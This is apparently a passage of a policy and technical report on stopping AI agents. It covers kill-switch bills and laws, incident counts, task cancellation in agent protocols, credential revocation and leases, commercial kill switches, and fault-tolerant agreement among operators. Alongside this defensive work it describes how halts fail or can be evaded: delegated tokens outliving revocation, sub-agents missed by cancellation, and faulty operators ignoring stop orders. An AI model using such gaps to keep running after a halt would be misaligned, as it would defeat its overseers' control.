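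Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. In late November it was still in committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the new Congress meets in January. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that a separate Senate bill had no timetable for a vote. The Senate then blocked Senator Kennedy's attempt to speed it up, according to a blog post, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026). Before Democrats won both houses in November, President Trump threatened to block their legislation, although *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

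Elsewhere, Perez finds only three laws in force that provide for stopping an AI system in operation.

| Law | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deploying company assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deploying company | Must suspend its own use if it has reason to consider the system a risk |
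| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, and the competent state agencies | Suspend or recall a system after a serious incident |

Article 14(4)(e) is the best known of these provisions, but it gives no public authority the power to press the stop button it describes. It also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes an agent that buys yoghurt. Article 93 is closer to what happened in June. It lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July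 2026, so the British government would have had to rely on other laws or on persuasion.

### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez found that about 80 percent of incidents involved no stop. This suggests that people rarely stop harmful AI systems, which makes laws on stopping them more important. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them independently. Where the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

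Only 241 of the 1,213 incidents involved a stop. Of these stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies imposed 34. Only 32 were automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Agentic systems showed the opposite pattern, with 30 of just 35 cases lacking the technology. But Perez's definition of agentic also includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about agents that trade with one another.

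The 80 percent figure partly reflects which incidents get reported. A halt that quietly prevents harm seldom makes the news, so it seldom enters the database. The coding was also strict and did not count a product's withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. Even so, the figure barely changes when the analysis is limited to incidents on which both models agreed throughout. The split between law and technology is less reliable. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent of cases, and one rule automatically treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

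### A wider power to halt, and its dangers

Perez would require whoever controls each of the six places to maintain a way of stopping agents there and to use it when ordered. In an emergency, a public agency could order computing companies, model hosts and the operators of gateways, which carry agents' requests, to interrupt a specified activity. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, limit the disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency justified it again. The companies involved would also need an interruption plan before their agents started work.

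Without such duties, a joint halt depends on goodwill. Perez gives the example of the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The EU AI Act requires suppliers of a high-risk system's components to agree in writing on how they will help its provider comply with the Act, but does not specify their duties to one another when the system has to stop.

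An agency that could reach all six places would hold great power over any business, newspaper or political campaign that used agents. Governments can already get companies to comply without a formal power, as when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest, although only voluntary agreements were involved. Dividing the power among several agencies would reduce the danger of abuse but make it harder to stop several companies at once. Giving more people the power to halt agents also gives attackers more identities to forge, a risk the 2023 Polish railway attack showed in another setting. Perez therefore wants systems to authenticate every stop command.

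Reviewing a halt afterward is a weak protection when the halt does the damage. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary took up to five days to decide, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not decide. The company could also go to court, but the losses from a mistaken halt can continue after it ends. After the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, rigs left the region and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

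The bill does not compensate operators for a wrongful halt or protect providers from their customers' claims. A provider that obeys a government order can cite the order in its defense, but one that halts a customer's agents on its own judgment, or because of a rival's warning, can rely only on its contract. Providers therefore have a reason to wait for an order even when they see the danger before the government does. *Deployment Corrections* also warned that a company that shut down its model could lose ground to less cautious competitors, and argued that providers might need outside support to act responsibly.

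Competition law complicates the remedy for automatic switching, because that remedy requires rival providers to refuse the same requests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that an agreement among AI companies to pause development or delay releases could count as restricting output under US antitrust law. According to the paper, the risk is small when companies pause voluntarily. Briefly halting one dangerous group of agents is much narrower than pausing development, but an agreement among several providers to cut off the same customer could look like a boycott. A government order to each provider would remove the need for an agreement.

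Sharing warnings is safer than agreeing on a response. The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Such an alert would let each provider check its own customers and decide separately whether to stop serving them. No provider would have to act, and an agent could keep running as long as one provider kept answering its requests.

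## Halting by withdrawing credentials

An agent that can switch model providers can keep running after one provider halts it. But any agent that pays, books or buys also needs credentials for the services it uses, and whoever issued a credential can withdraw it. Hugging Face ended the July 2026 intrusion partly by withdrawing credentials.

If company A wants to stop the yoghurt order that company B's agent is working on, it can ask the agent to cancel the task. It can also revoke the payment token it gave B, declaring it invalid before it expires. Or, if A issued the token as a lease (a permission that expires unless renewed), it can stop renewing it.

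| | Cancel the task | Revoke the credential | Let the lease expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A does | Sends a request to B's agent | Declares the token invalid | Stops renewing |
| Who has to cooperate | B's agent | Every service that accepts the token, by checking for revocation | Every service that accepts the token, by checking the expiry time |
| If A's message gets lost | The work continues | The token keeps working | Nothing changes, since A sends no message |
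| Delay | Seconds, if B's agent complies | Seconds to months, depending on how services check | The remaining lifetime and a little more |

Enforcing a halt should not depend on the agent's compliance, because the fault that makes the halt necessary may also stop the agent from obeying it.

### Asking an agent to cancel

More than 150 organizations have adopted A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Its first stable version dates from March 2026. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a cancellation goes as follows:

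1. A's agent sends the order, and B's agent creates a task with its own ID number.
2. To cancel, A's agent sends a Cancel Task request with that ID.
3. B's agent tries to stop the task and returns the task's updated state. It returns an error if the task has already ended or if it cannot find the task.
4. A's agent can repeat the request without causing any further effect, and can ask for the task's state at any time.

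B's agent must answer the cancellation request but does not have to cancel the task, since it may not support cancellation at that stage of the work. Its answer can also be ambiguous. "Task not found" can mean that B's agent canceled the task earlier and deleted the record, that the ID is wrong, or that A has no right to see the task. The specification discourages servers from distinguishing a missing task from a forbidden one, because the difference could leak information. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the company's version of the operation, says that the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but a lack of updates does not prove that the work has stopped.

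By default, a request gets no response until the task ends or needs more input, according to *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers. A's agent may therefore still be waiting for the task's ID when A wants to cancel, and would first have to ask B's agent for a list of A's tasks and pick out the right one. A can see only its own tasks, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the list to find work that someone else had ordered.

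The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the step below, in which an agent calls a tool such as B's warehouse system. Under its current rules, in *Cancellation* (2026), the agent's program can cancel a request to a tool on the same machine by sending a notice with the request's ID and, optionally, a reason. If the tool is on the web, the program closes the connection on which it was waiting for the response, and the tool's server must treat that as a cancellation. The server should then stop work on the request and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognize the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

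The server sends no acknowledgment, and the agent's program should ignore any response that arrives late. This is reasonable when a user has lost interest in a search, but in a halt, the late response may be the only evidence that B's sub-agent charged the deposit.

Long jobs, called tasks, follow different rules, and in July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) moved them into an optional extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* lets the server alone decide whether to turn a tool call into a task. If it does, the agent's program must send a separate request to cancel the task. The server must acknowledge that request but can keep working, and the task may still end as "completed". The program is allowed to delete its own records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, even though someone may later need them to work out what happened.

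A task can also have a time limit. Once it passes, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but unlike a lease, the limit does not require the server to stop the underlying work.

### Sub-agents

An A2A cancel request names one task. B's agent does not have to reveal its plans or tools, so A cannot name the tasks that B's agent has delegated. The cancellation reaches the packing sub-agent and C's freight agent only if B's agent has kept a list of the tasks it delegated and sends a new cancel request for each. C's agent must then do the same for any tasks it has delegated.

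Developers often have to build a way to pass cancellations between agents themselves. In *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a developer with three levels of agents, each running as a separate service, asks how a user's click on "cancel" can reach the lowest one. Some platforms pass cancellations on automatically among the tasks they run. Trigger.dev, a service that runs background jobs, used to cancel only the parent task. In *Task cancellation propagation*, Allam announced that it would also cancel any child tasks whose results the parent was waiting for, and their children in turn. Tasks that the parent started without waiting for their results keep running, and a child that is about to finish may still do so.

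That exception matters for trade between companies. B's agent has no reason to wait while a truck crosses the country, so a cancellation would miss tasks like the truck booking. Even if every operator passes cancellations on, the operators still have to agree on whether all the subtasks have ended.

### What browsers learned about revocation

If A revokes the payment token, the bank needs a way to learn that the token has been revoked. Some services check with the issuer every time they receive a token. Others check only the issuer's signature and the expiry date, which is faster and works even when the issuer is offline. But a revoked token still has a valid signature, so these services accept it until it expires.

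Web browsers have faced the same choice for decades. A secure website sends the browser a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the authority revokes it and browsers detect the revocation.

Certificate authorities originally published lists of revoked certificates, and a browser had to download a whole list to check one website. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed software flaw in April 2014, site owners replaced so many certificates that one authority's list suddenly grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes.

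Online status checks, known as OCSP, avoided the long lists by letting the browser ask the authority for a signed answer about a single certificate. If browsers refused to open a site when no answer came, an outage at one authority would take down every site that used it. Refusing could also lock users out of hotel and airport networks, which block most traffic until the user logs in, because the login page may itself need a certificate check. Browsers therefore usually opened the site anyway. But an attacker who can intercept a victim's connection to use a stolen key can usually block the status check too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared such checks in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making most of them.

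In October 2016, the certificate authority GlobalSign's status servers mistakenly reported some valid certificates as revoked. Browsers stored these responses, so some users could not reach the affected sites for up to four days, even though GlobalSign corrected the mistake much sooner.

The industry has since moved toward shorter lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, in which authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that is the largest authority, shut down its online status service on August 6, 2025. It objected that the checks told an authority which sites people were visiting, and the service was expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now also offers certificates that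 last about six days, which is short enough that the Forum's rules don't require a way to revoke them.

Certificate revocation is still in use. Let's Encrypt publishes revocation lists, and since 2025 Firefox has downloaded a compressed version that covers nearly all revoked certificates. Firefox checks certificates against its local copy, so an attacker cannot defeat the check by blocking a single request. Google also sends Chrome a list, but it is much more selective.

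This history supports leases for agents, because a service refuses access by default if a lease is not renewed. But web certificates last far too long for this purpose. The whole attack on Hugging Face took no more than a third of the lifetime of a six-day certificate. The web also has a few browser makers that can push a list of revoked certificates to billions of devices, whereas nobody can push such a list to every bank, warehouse and booking system that an agent might use.

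### Passing revocations between companies

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in, approved a partial answer in September 2025. Its Shared Signals specifications let one company tell another that an account, session or credential is no longer safe to accept. The two companies first set up a stream, a standing arrangement under which one sends security events and the other receives them. If A has a stream to the bank, withdrawing the payment token would work like this:

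1. A's system writes an event, such as "session revoked", that identifies the account or session concerned and can include the time and a reason. It signs the event.
2. It sends the event to the bank at once, or holds it until the bank's system next asks for new events.
3. The bank's system checks the signature and acknowledges receipt.
4. The bank decides what to do, which would normally mean ending the session and refusing further payments.

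The acknowledgment covers only the third step. In the underlying format, an event is a statement of fact about an account, not a command, so the bank can apply its own policy. Like a halt message, an event has an issuer and a subject, but it gives A no halt authority over the bank. When no events arrive, the bank can request a verification event to help determine whether the connection is broken or there is nothing to report.

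Streams suit companies that already know each other, such as members of a marketplace. The companies have to agree beforehand on how to identify an account, which is harder with agents because one operator may start thousands in a day.

When a system combines signals with leases, a signal can stop an agent within seconds, and the lease still runs out if the signal gets lost. But companies with fast signals are tempted to lengthen their leases. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, lets tokens last up to 28 hours because participating services normally learn of important events within about 15 minutes. Longer-lasting tokens need far fewer renewals, but if a signal fails, the token can take more than a day to expire.

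### How long a lease takes to stop an agent

Suppose the payment token is a five-minute lease and A decides at 10:00:00 to stop renewing it. In the worst case, A's system renewed the lease an instant earlier, so it runs until 10:05:00. The bank's clock is ten seconds slow, so the bank accepts the token until 10:05:10. Just before then, B's sub-agent starts a batch of payments that takes two minutes. The last payment goes through at 10:07:10, seven minutes and ten seconds after A's decision.

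In general, the worst-case halt delay is

*D = r + e + a*

where *r* is the lease's remaining lifetime, *e* is the largest clock error between the issuer and the service that checks the lease, and *a* is the longest action that can be in progress when the lease expires. The remaining lifetime is never more than the full length of the lease. If agents renew only at the last moment, it averages half that length.

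Each term can grow without anyone noticing. Services often deliberately tolerate some clock error to avoid rejecting valid tokens, and Microsoft's standard token-checking library for .NET allows five minutes by default. With that setting, the same lease could take twelve minutes to stop the payments. The last term, *a*, depends on when the service checks the lease. If the bank checks it before each payment rather than only at the start of the batch, *a* shrinks to the time one payment takes. Zhu and Wang's check at the last point before an action takes effect would do the same. For a truck already on the road, *a* is the rest of the journey, which no lease can shorten.

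The formula also assumes that all the issuer's servers stop renewing credentials at the same moment. If A needs a minute to tell them all, that minute adds to the formula's result.

### Leases passed down a chain

Delegation makes the delay longer. Suppose A gives B's agent a five-minute lease, B's agent issues its own five-minute token to a payment sub-agent, and the sub-agent issues another to an outside payment agent. B's agent can issue a fresh token just before its own lease ends, and the sub-agent can do so again just before that token ends. Writing *L* for the length of each lease, the worst case for *n* links is

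*D = (L₁ + e₁) + (L₂ + e₂) + … + (Lₙ + eₙ) + a*

With three links, ten seconds of clock error at each and a two-minute final action, the delay is 17 minutes and 30 seconds. This figure assumes that each link stops issuing tokens once its own lease expires. If one link never checks whether its lease has expired, the chain below it can keep running indefinitely.

OAuth, the standard that most web services use for delegated access, has a procedure for exchanging one token for another, but the exchange creates no lasting connection between the two. Whether revoking the old token affects the new one depends on how a company has built its system.

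A better rule is that no token may outlast the one it came from. If A's lease expires at 10:05:00, every token further down the chain must expire by then. The worst case then returns to 7 minutes and 10 seconds, however long the chain is. Macaroons, a type of credential that Google researchers described in 2014, make the rule enforceable. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions, such as an earlier expiry time, but cannot remove existing ones.

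Tokens that expire with the original lease have to be renewed more often. If B's agent passes on a token four minutes into a five-minute lease, that token lasts only one minute. Each renewal has to reach every agent in the chain before the old tokens expire, so an agent that is too slow to pass it on would cut off all the agents below it.

The rule also limits only the powers that A granted. B's agent reserves crates in B's warehouse with B's own credentials, and C's agent books drivers on C's account, so when A's lease expires, the payments stop but the packing and booking continue. For A's halt to stop this work too, B and C would have to build A's lease into their own systems, for example by making each reservation lapse when the customer's lease does. They might agree to that for a regular customer, since packing an order that nobody will pay for is a loss to them too, but they would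 want to limit the arrangement because it lets A interrupt their work.

### The cost of renewal and the danger of an outage

One million agents on five-minute leases need about 3,333 renewals a second (1,000,000 ÷ 300). The table uses the same ten-second clock error and two-minute action as the example.

| Lease length | Renewals a second for one million agents | Worst-case halt delay |
|---|---|---|
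| 1 minute | 16,667 | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 3,333 | 7 minutes 10 seconds |
| 1 hour | 278 | 1 hour 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| 1 day | 12 | 24 hours 2 minutes 10 seconds |

The load from five-minute leases is manageable. Let's Encrypt's status service handled about forty times as many requests as they would need. This comparison somewhat understates the work leases require, because most of the status answers were stored copies, whereas each renewal needs a fresh decision and a new signature. Shortening the leases to less than a minute brings little benefit here, since the two-minute action then accounts for most of the delay.

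The more serious drawback is that every agent now depends on the issuer. If the issuer goes down, no agent can renew its lease, and all one million lose access within five minutes. This halts healthy and faulty agents alike, without anyone having ordered it, at whatever point in their work their leases expire.

Large credential issuers sometimes fail. On December 14, 2020, an error in an automated system for allocating capacity left Google unable to issue credentials to its users for 47 minutes, and nearly every Google service that required a login stopped working. Agents with five-minute leases from such an issuer would all have stopped early in the outage and stayed stopped for at least 40 minutes. An attacker who can overload the issuer can cause the same halt without forging any messages.

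Renewing leases early gives some protection against outages. If agents renew only at the last moment, a two-minute outage cuts off 40 percent of them. If they renew when a third of the lease remains, none loses access in the first 100 seconds, and a two-minute outage cuts off only about 10 percent. Early renewal raises the load to 5,000 renewals a second. It also increases the average halt delay, because agents hold fresher leases, but the worst-case delay stays the same. If a million agents all request new leases in the first minute after an outage, the issuer has to handle nearly 17,000 requests a second or fail again. Agents can avoid this surge by waiting a random time before they retry.

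A backup issuer would help with longer outages, but a halt would then have to reach both issuers, and an agent that the first had refused could try the second. Letting services accept expired leases during an outage is riskier and repeats the browsers' mistake, because anyone who wanted to keep a faulty agent running would only have to block access to its issuer.

A narrower fallback seems safer, in which the issuer gives each agent a second, longer-lived credential that allows only a few steps toward a safe state, such as telling a driver where to take the load. When the main lease expired, the agent could take no new orders but could still finish safely. This would be close to a category 2 stop, so the list of permitted steps has to be short in case the agent is faulty.

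### What commercial kill switches reach

Companies can already buy products called kill switches for agents. Okta, which manages logins and access for businesses, describes its own as a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. After that the agent cannot get new tokens, but the ones it holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Forgetting to revoke them makes the shutdown a halt by lease. Disabling the authorization server will presumably also cut off any other agents that use it.

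Okta plans automatic triggers for its switch but has not released any, so suspicious behavior does not yet activate it. For now, the company advises customers who want a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The delay therefore includes the time staff take to notice an alert, decide it is genuine and carry out the instructions.

A CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in September 2026, at least not in the form customers might expect. CrowdStrike announced one on November 3. On its release page, CrowdStrike (2026) claims that the switch "terminates malicious agents in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in the customer's organization. It would do so through the security program that customers install on their computers. It is less clear what the product could do on the day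 it was announced.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) gives a narrower account, in which the control available at launch cuts an agent off from its models by blocking its requests at a gateway, a checkpoint for the customer's AI traffic. The ability to end the agent's program on the computer itself was still in development, with no release date, as were controls over cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. CrowdStrike's summary of its November 4 blog post is closer to this account than its release page is. The summary describes quick control over access to models and a "foundation for coordinated agent containment". The release page carries a notice that it may describe features not yet available.

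If the narrower account is right, the November release is a small-scale version of the Fable withdrawal. It would stop one customer's agent from choosing its next step, provided the agent's requests go through the gateway, but it would not revoke the agent's credentials or cancel its pending actions. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called such a switch an emergency brake and "not a rewind button".

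CrowdStrike also sells an identity service that is closer to a lease because it grants an agent access only for the length of a task, according to the same SiliconANGLE report. CrowdStrike claims that the service can revoke access when it detects a risk, and that it tracks who is responsible when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent. Such tracking would address the lost link between tokens in a delegation chain, at least for the agents and services whose access CrowdStrike manages.

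The customer's own administrators control Okta's and CrowdStrike's switches. Company A could buy either product and stop its own purchasing agent more quickly, but it would gain no control over B's packing sub-agent or C's freight agent.

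## Agreeing on a halt when some operators are faulty

Suppose seven companies trade through agents on a marketplace: A (a grocery chain), B (a dairy), C (a freight broker), D (a bank), E (a warehouse company), F (a packaging supplier) and G (an insurer). Their agents have started sending one another duplicate orders, and A wants all seven operators to stop their agents. A can stop its own agent and withdraw its own credentials, but only the other operators can stop theirs. Up to two of the seven operators may be faulty, and nobody knows in advance which. A faulty operator may have crashed, may ignore the halt because the duplicates earn it money, or may tell B that the halt is on and C that it is off.

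What the five honest operators can achieve depends on whether they can sign messages, how late a message can arrive and, above all, what they need to agree on.

### Two honest operators and an unreliable connection

Agreement can be impossible even when nobody lies. In the two generals problem, two armies camp on opposite sides of an enemy city. They win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. Their messengers must pass the city, where the enemy may capture them. One general proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that the proposal arrived. The other sends a confirmation but cannot know whether it arrived, and every further confirmation has the same problem.

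More confirmations do not help. If some exchange of messages worked, there would be a shortest one that did. Its last message could get lost, so its sender would have to attack whether or not it arrived, and the other general would have to attack even without receiving it. The exchange would therefore work without that message, which contradicts its being the shortest.

The proof assumes that any message can get lost and that the generals insist on certainty that both will act or neither will. A halt usually doesn't require that certainty, because an operator that stops alone only loses some business. A can stop its own agent at once and keep resending the halt message until B confirms. If half of all messages get lost, ten attempts in a row will all fail about one time in a thousand. The problem returns when stopping alone does harm, as when C's agent abandons a driver while B's agent is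 still loading the truck.

### When an operator lies

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants through reliable messengers. Some of these officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander gave.

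Three operators cannot guarantee agreement on a halt if one of them lies. Suppose A tells B to stop, and C tells B that A's order was to continue. B cannot tell whether C is lying about A's order or A gave the two of them different orders. If A is honest, B has to stop, so B must always follow the order it received directly from A. The same reasoning applies to C, so a dishonest A can tell B to stop and C to continue, and both will obey.

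In general, *n* operators can agree on a halt despite *f* liars only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Seven operators are enough to cope with two liars, but six are too few. If six could do it, three companies could each play the part of two operators and cope with one liar, which is impossible.

Lamport and colleagues' procedure for this case takes three rounds of messages. A sends its message to the other operators, they report to one another what A told them, and then they report what they heard in those reports. Finally, they take majorities. Seven operators send 156 messages in total. The procedure works only if every message arrives, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone can tell when an expected message is missing.

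If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the honest operators can agree no matter how many of the others are faulty, so they no longer need a two-thirds majority. C can't invent an order from A, because it would need A's signature. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C discover this as soon as they compare the orders. They can then apply a rule chosen beforehand, such as stopping whenever orders conflict.

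Signed orders also work in a network where many companies have no direct connection. If C deals only with B, a halt message from A can reach C through B, and B cannot alter it unnoticed. The order can reach every honest operator as long as the honest operators form one connected group. An honest operator connected to the others only through faulty ones may never receive the order, and no procedure can guarantee that it will.

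### When nobody can tell slow from dead

Even with signatures, these solutions rely on deadlines, because an operator must eventually decide that a missing message will not come. On the internet, a silent operator may have crashed, or its reply may arrive a second after the deadline.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group will ever settle a yes-or-no question if messages can take any length of time, the participants have no synchronized clocks, and one participant may stop without warning. This holds even if nobody lies, every message arrives intact, and no others fail.

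The proof starts from a situation in which both answers are still possible. To reach a decision, the group must take a step that rules one of them out. The paper shows that an unlucky series of delays can always postpone that step, leaving the group undecided for as long as the delays continue.

Practical systems reach agreement by relaxing one of the assumptions. Some add randomness, so that the probability of never deciding is zero. Bracha and Toueg (1985), in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, obtained agreement this way by assuming that message delays are random, and their method tolerates two liars among seven participants. Many other systems use a leader and replace it if its proposal doesn't get enough support before a timeout. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that several faulty leaders in a row can make this very slow. With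 a 30-second timeout, the two faulty operators could delay the marketplace's halt by a minute, during which the duplicate orders would continue.

If message delays have no limit, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to agree on a halt when *f* of them are faulty, even if members sign their messages. Signatures reduce that number only when delays are limited.

### A plain stop needs less than agreement

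The 1985 result is about consensus, in which a group has to choose one of several options. A one-way stop does not require a choice and works as long as every honest operator receives the same order and obeys it on arrival, even if one receives it minutes after another.

The difference is whether the order of messages matters. *The End of Consensus Research?*, by Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues at EPFL (2026), uses the standard definition that two commands commute if swapping them changes neither the final state nor the responses. Two stop commands commute. If B receives "stop payments" and then "stop shipping", and C receives them in the opposite order, both agents end up with payments and shipping stopped. A stop and a restart do not commute, because if B receives the stop last and C receives the restart last, B stays idle while C resumes work.

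| What the seven operators want | What it takes | Can delays prevent it forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the order arrives | Reliable broadcast | No, provided messages arrive eventually |
| Stop at one agreed point, such as after order 4,112 | Consensus | Yes, unless delays have a limit or the procedure uses chance |
| Resume, when several operators may order stops and restarts | Consensus | Yes, with the same exceptions |

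Stopping at one agreed point would leave all seven companies with matching records, but some may already have processed order 4,113 when the proposal arrives. The companies would then have to agree on a later point while still trading. Operators that need to stop a dangerous fault should therefore stop first and reconcile their records afterward.

Resuming is easier if only one company may order it. That company can number its messages so that the others can follow them in order. But if that company is faulty or offline, nobody else can restart the marketplace.

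### Bracha's broadcast with seven operators

Reliable broadcast is a way of sending one message to a group so that the honest members all receive the same version or none accepts any. Gabriel Bracha devised the best-known method in the 1980s. It needs no deadlines and no signatures, as long as the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets out the steps and short proofs. For seven operators, two of them possibly faulty, it goes like this:

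1. A sends the halt message to all seven operators, including itself.
2. Each operator repeats the message to everyone as an "echo". It echoes only the first version it receives from A.
3. An operator that has received the same echo from five operators sends everyone a message marked "ready".
4. An operator that has received "ready" from three operators sends "ready" too, even if it has seen too few echoes.
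5. An operator that has received "ready" from five operators stops its agents.

Requiring five echoes prevents two versions from both succeeding. Any two groups of five among seven operators share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7 = 3). At most two of those are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest operator echoes only one version.

Steps 4 and 5 ensure that no honest operator stops alone. If B has five "ready" messages, at least three came from honest operators, which sent them to everyone. Those three are enough to make every other honest operator send "ready". All five honest operators then receive the five messages they need. When A is honest, the halt succeeds even if both faulty operators stay silent, and it takes at most 90 messages between companies.

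Suppose A is faulty and G is its accomplice. A sends "stop everything" to B, C and D, and "stop payments only" to E and F. The narrower order can collect at most four echoes, from E, F, A and G, so it fails. "Stop everything" can collect five, but only if A and G echo it. If they echo it only to B, B is the only honest operator that sends "ready", and no honest operator stops. If they also send "ready" to C, C has three such messages and sends its own. Only B, C, A and G have then sent "ready", which is too few for anyone to stop. Once A and G get a third honest operator to send "ready", the remaining two do the same and all five honest operators stop.

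A faulty sender can therefore prevent its own halt from taking effect, but it cannot make some honest operators stop while others keep running. If A's halt doesn't take effect and the duplicates continue, B can broadcast its own halt.

A faulty operator such as G can take part in every step, receive the order and still keep its agents running, so the other operators still need to refuse its requests and withdraw its credentials. The broadcast is also guaranteed to succeed only eventually, with no time limit, and in the meantime some operators have stopped while others are still trading.

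Operators also have to keep the halt software running when they stop their agents. If two operators stay silent, reaching any count of five requires messages from all five honest operators. If D switched off its whole system on receiving A's first message, the others could collect only four echoes and would never stop. Mizrahi Erbes and Wattenhofer, in *Quit-Resistant Reliable Broadcast and Efficient Terminating Gather*, found a related flaw in systems that run many broadcasts in parallel and let participants leave some of them early, which ordinary reliable broadcast does not support.

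Operators can skip the echoes if halt messages are signed and every operator has promised to obey each valid one. An operator that receives a valid halt message forwards it to all the others and then stops. If A signs two versions, every operator receives and carries out both, which does no more harm than carrying out the wider order alone. Bracha's longer procedure is worth using when only one version may take effect.

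### How many signatures a halt should need

So far any one of the seven could stop the other six, which a faulty operator would be free to abuse. The marketplace can instead require several operators to sign a halt message before it binds all of them. That number is the threshold, *k*. It has to satisfy

*f* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* − *f*

which here means at least 3 and at most 5.

The lower bound prevents false halts. A threshold of 2 would let two faulty operators stop everyone without the consent of any honest operator, but a third signature has to come from an honest one. The upper bound prevents a veto. If two faulty operators refuse to sign, only five signatures are possible, so a threshold of 6 would let them block every halt. Bracha and Toueg rely on both facts in their own procedures, where a group larger than the number of faulty participants must include a correct one and nobody can safely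 wait for more than *n* − *f* replies.

| Threshold | Can the two faulty operators force a halt? | Can they block one? | Honest signatures needed if they refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | 3 |
| 4 | No | No | 4 |
| 5 | No | No | 5 |
| 6 | No | Yes | Not enough exist |

At a threshold of 3, the two faulty operators can stop the marketplace by misleading just one honest operator, while at 5, one honest company whose staff are asleep can delay a necessary halt. A threshold of 3 is the better choice if a mistaken stop loses an hour of orders and a missed one lets the duplicates multiply.

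Restarting requires five signatures. Any two groups of five share at least one honest operator, so two contradictory restart plans cannot both gather enough signatures if honest operators sign only one. Two groups of four may share only a faulty operator, which could sign both plans. Requiring five signatures does not guarantee that any plan will get them, since the honest operators may divide their signatures among several. Settling on one plan requires a consensus procedure, which is subject to the limits that Fischer and colleagues proved.

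The calculation assumes a fixed list of members. A company that joins under three names gets three signatures, and anyone who steals an honest operator's signing key adds one to *f*. A marketplace can check who its members are, but in an open environment many agents carry no verifiable identity, so nobody knows *n* or *f* and a threshold provides little assurance.

It also assumes that honest operators judge correctly. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, consider approvers that use AI models to decide what to sign. Such approvers can follow every rule, answer on time and never contradict themselves, and still approve the same mistake, because they share a model, a provider or a source of evidence. The paper adds two numbers to *f*. One, *e*, is how many honest approvers might endorse the same wrong decision. The other, *u*, is how many might fail to support a right one. With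 these added, the range for the threshold becomes

*f* + *e* + 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*

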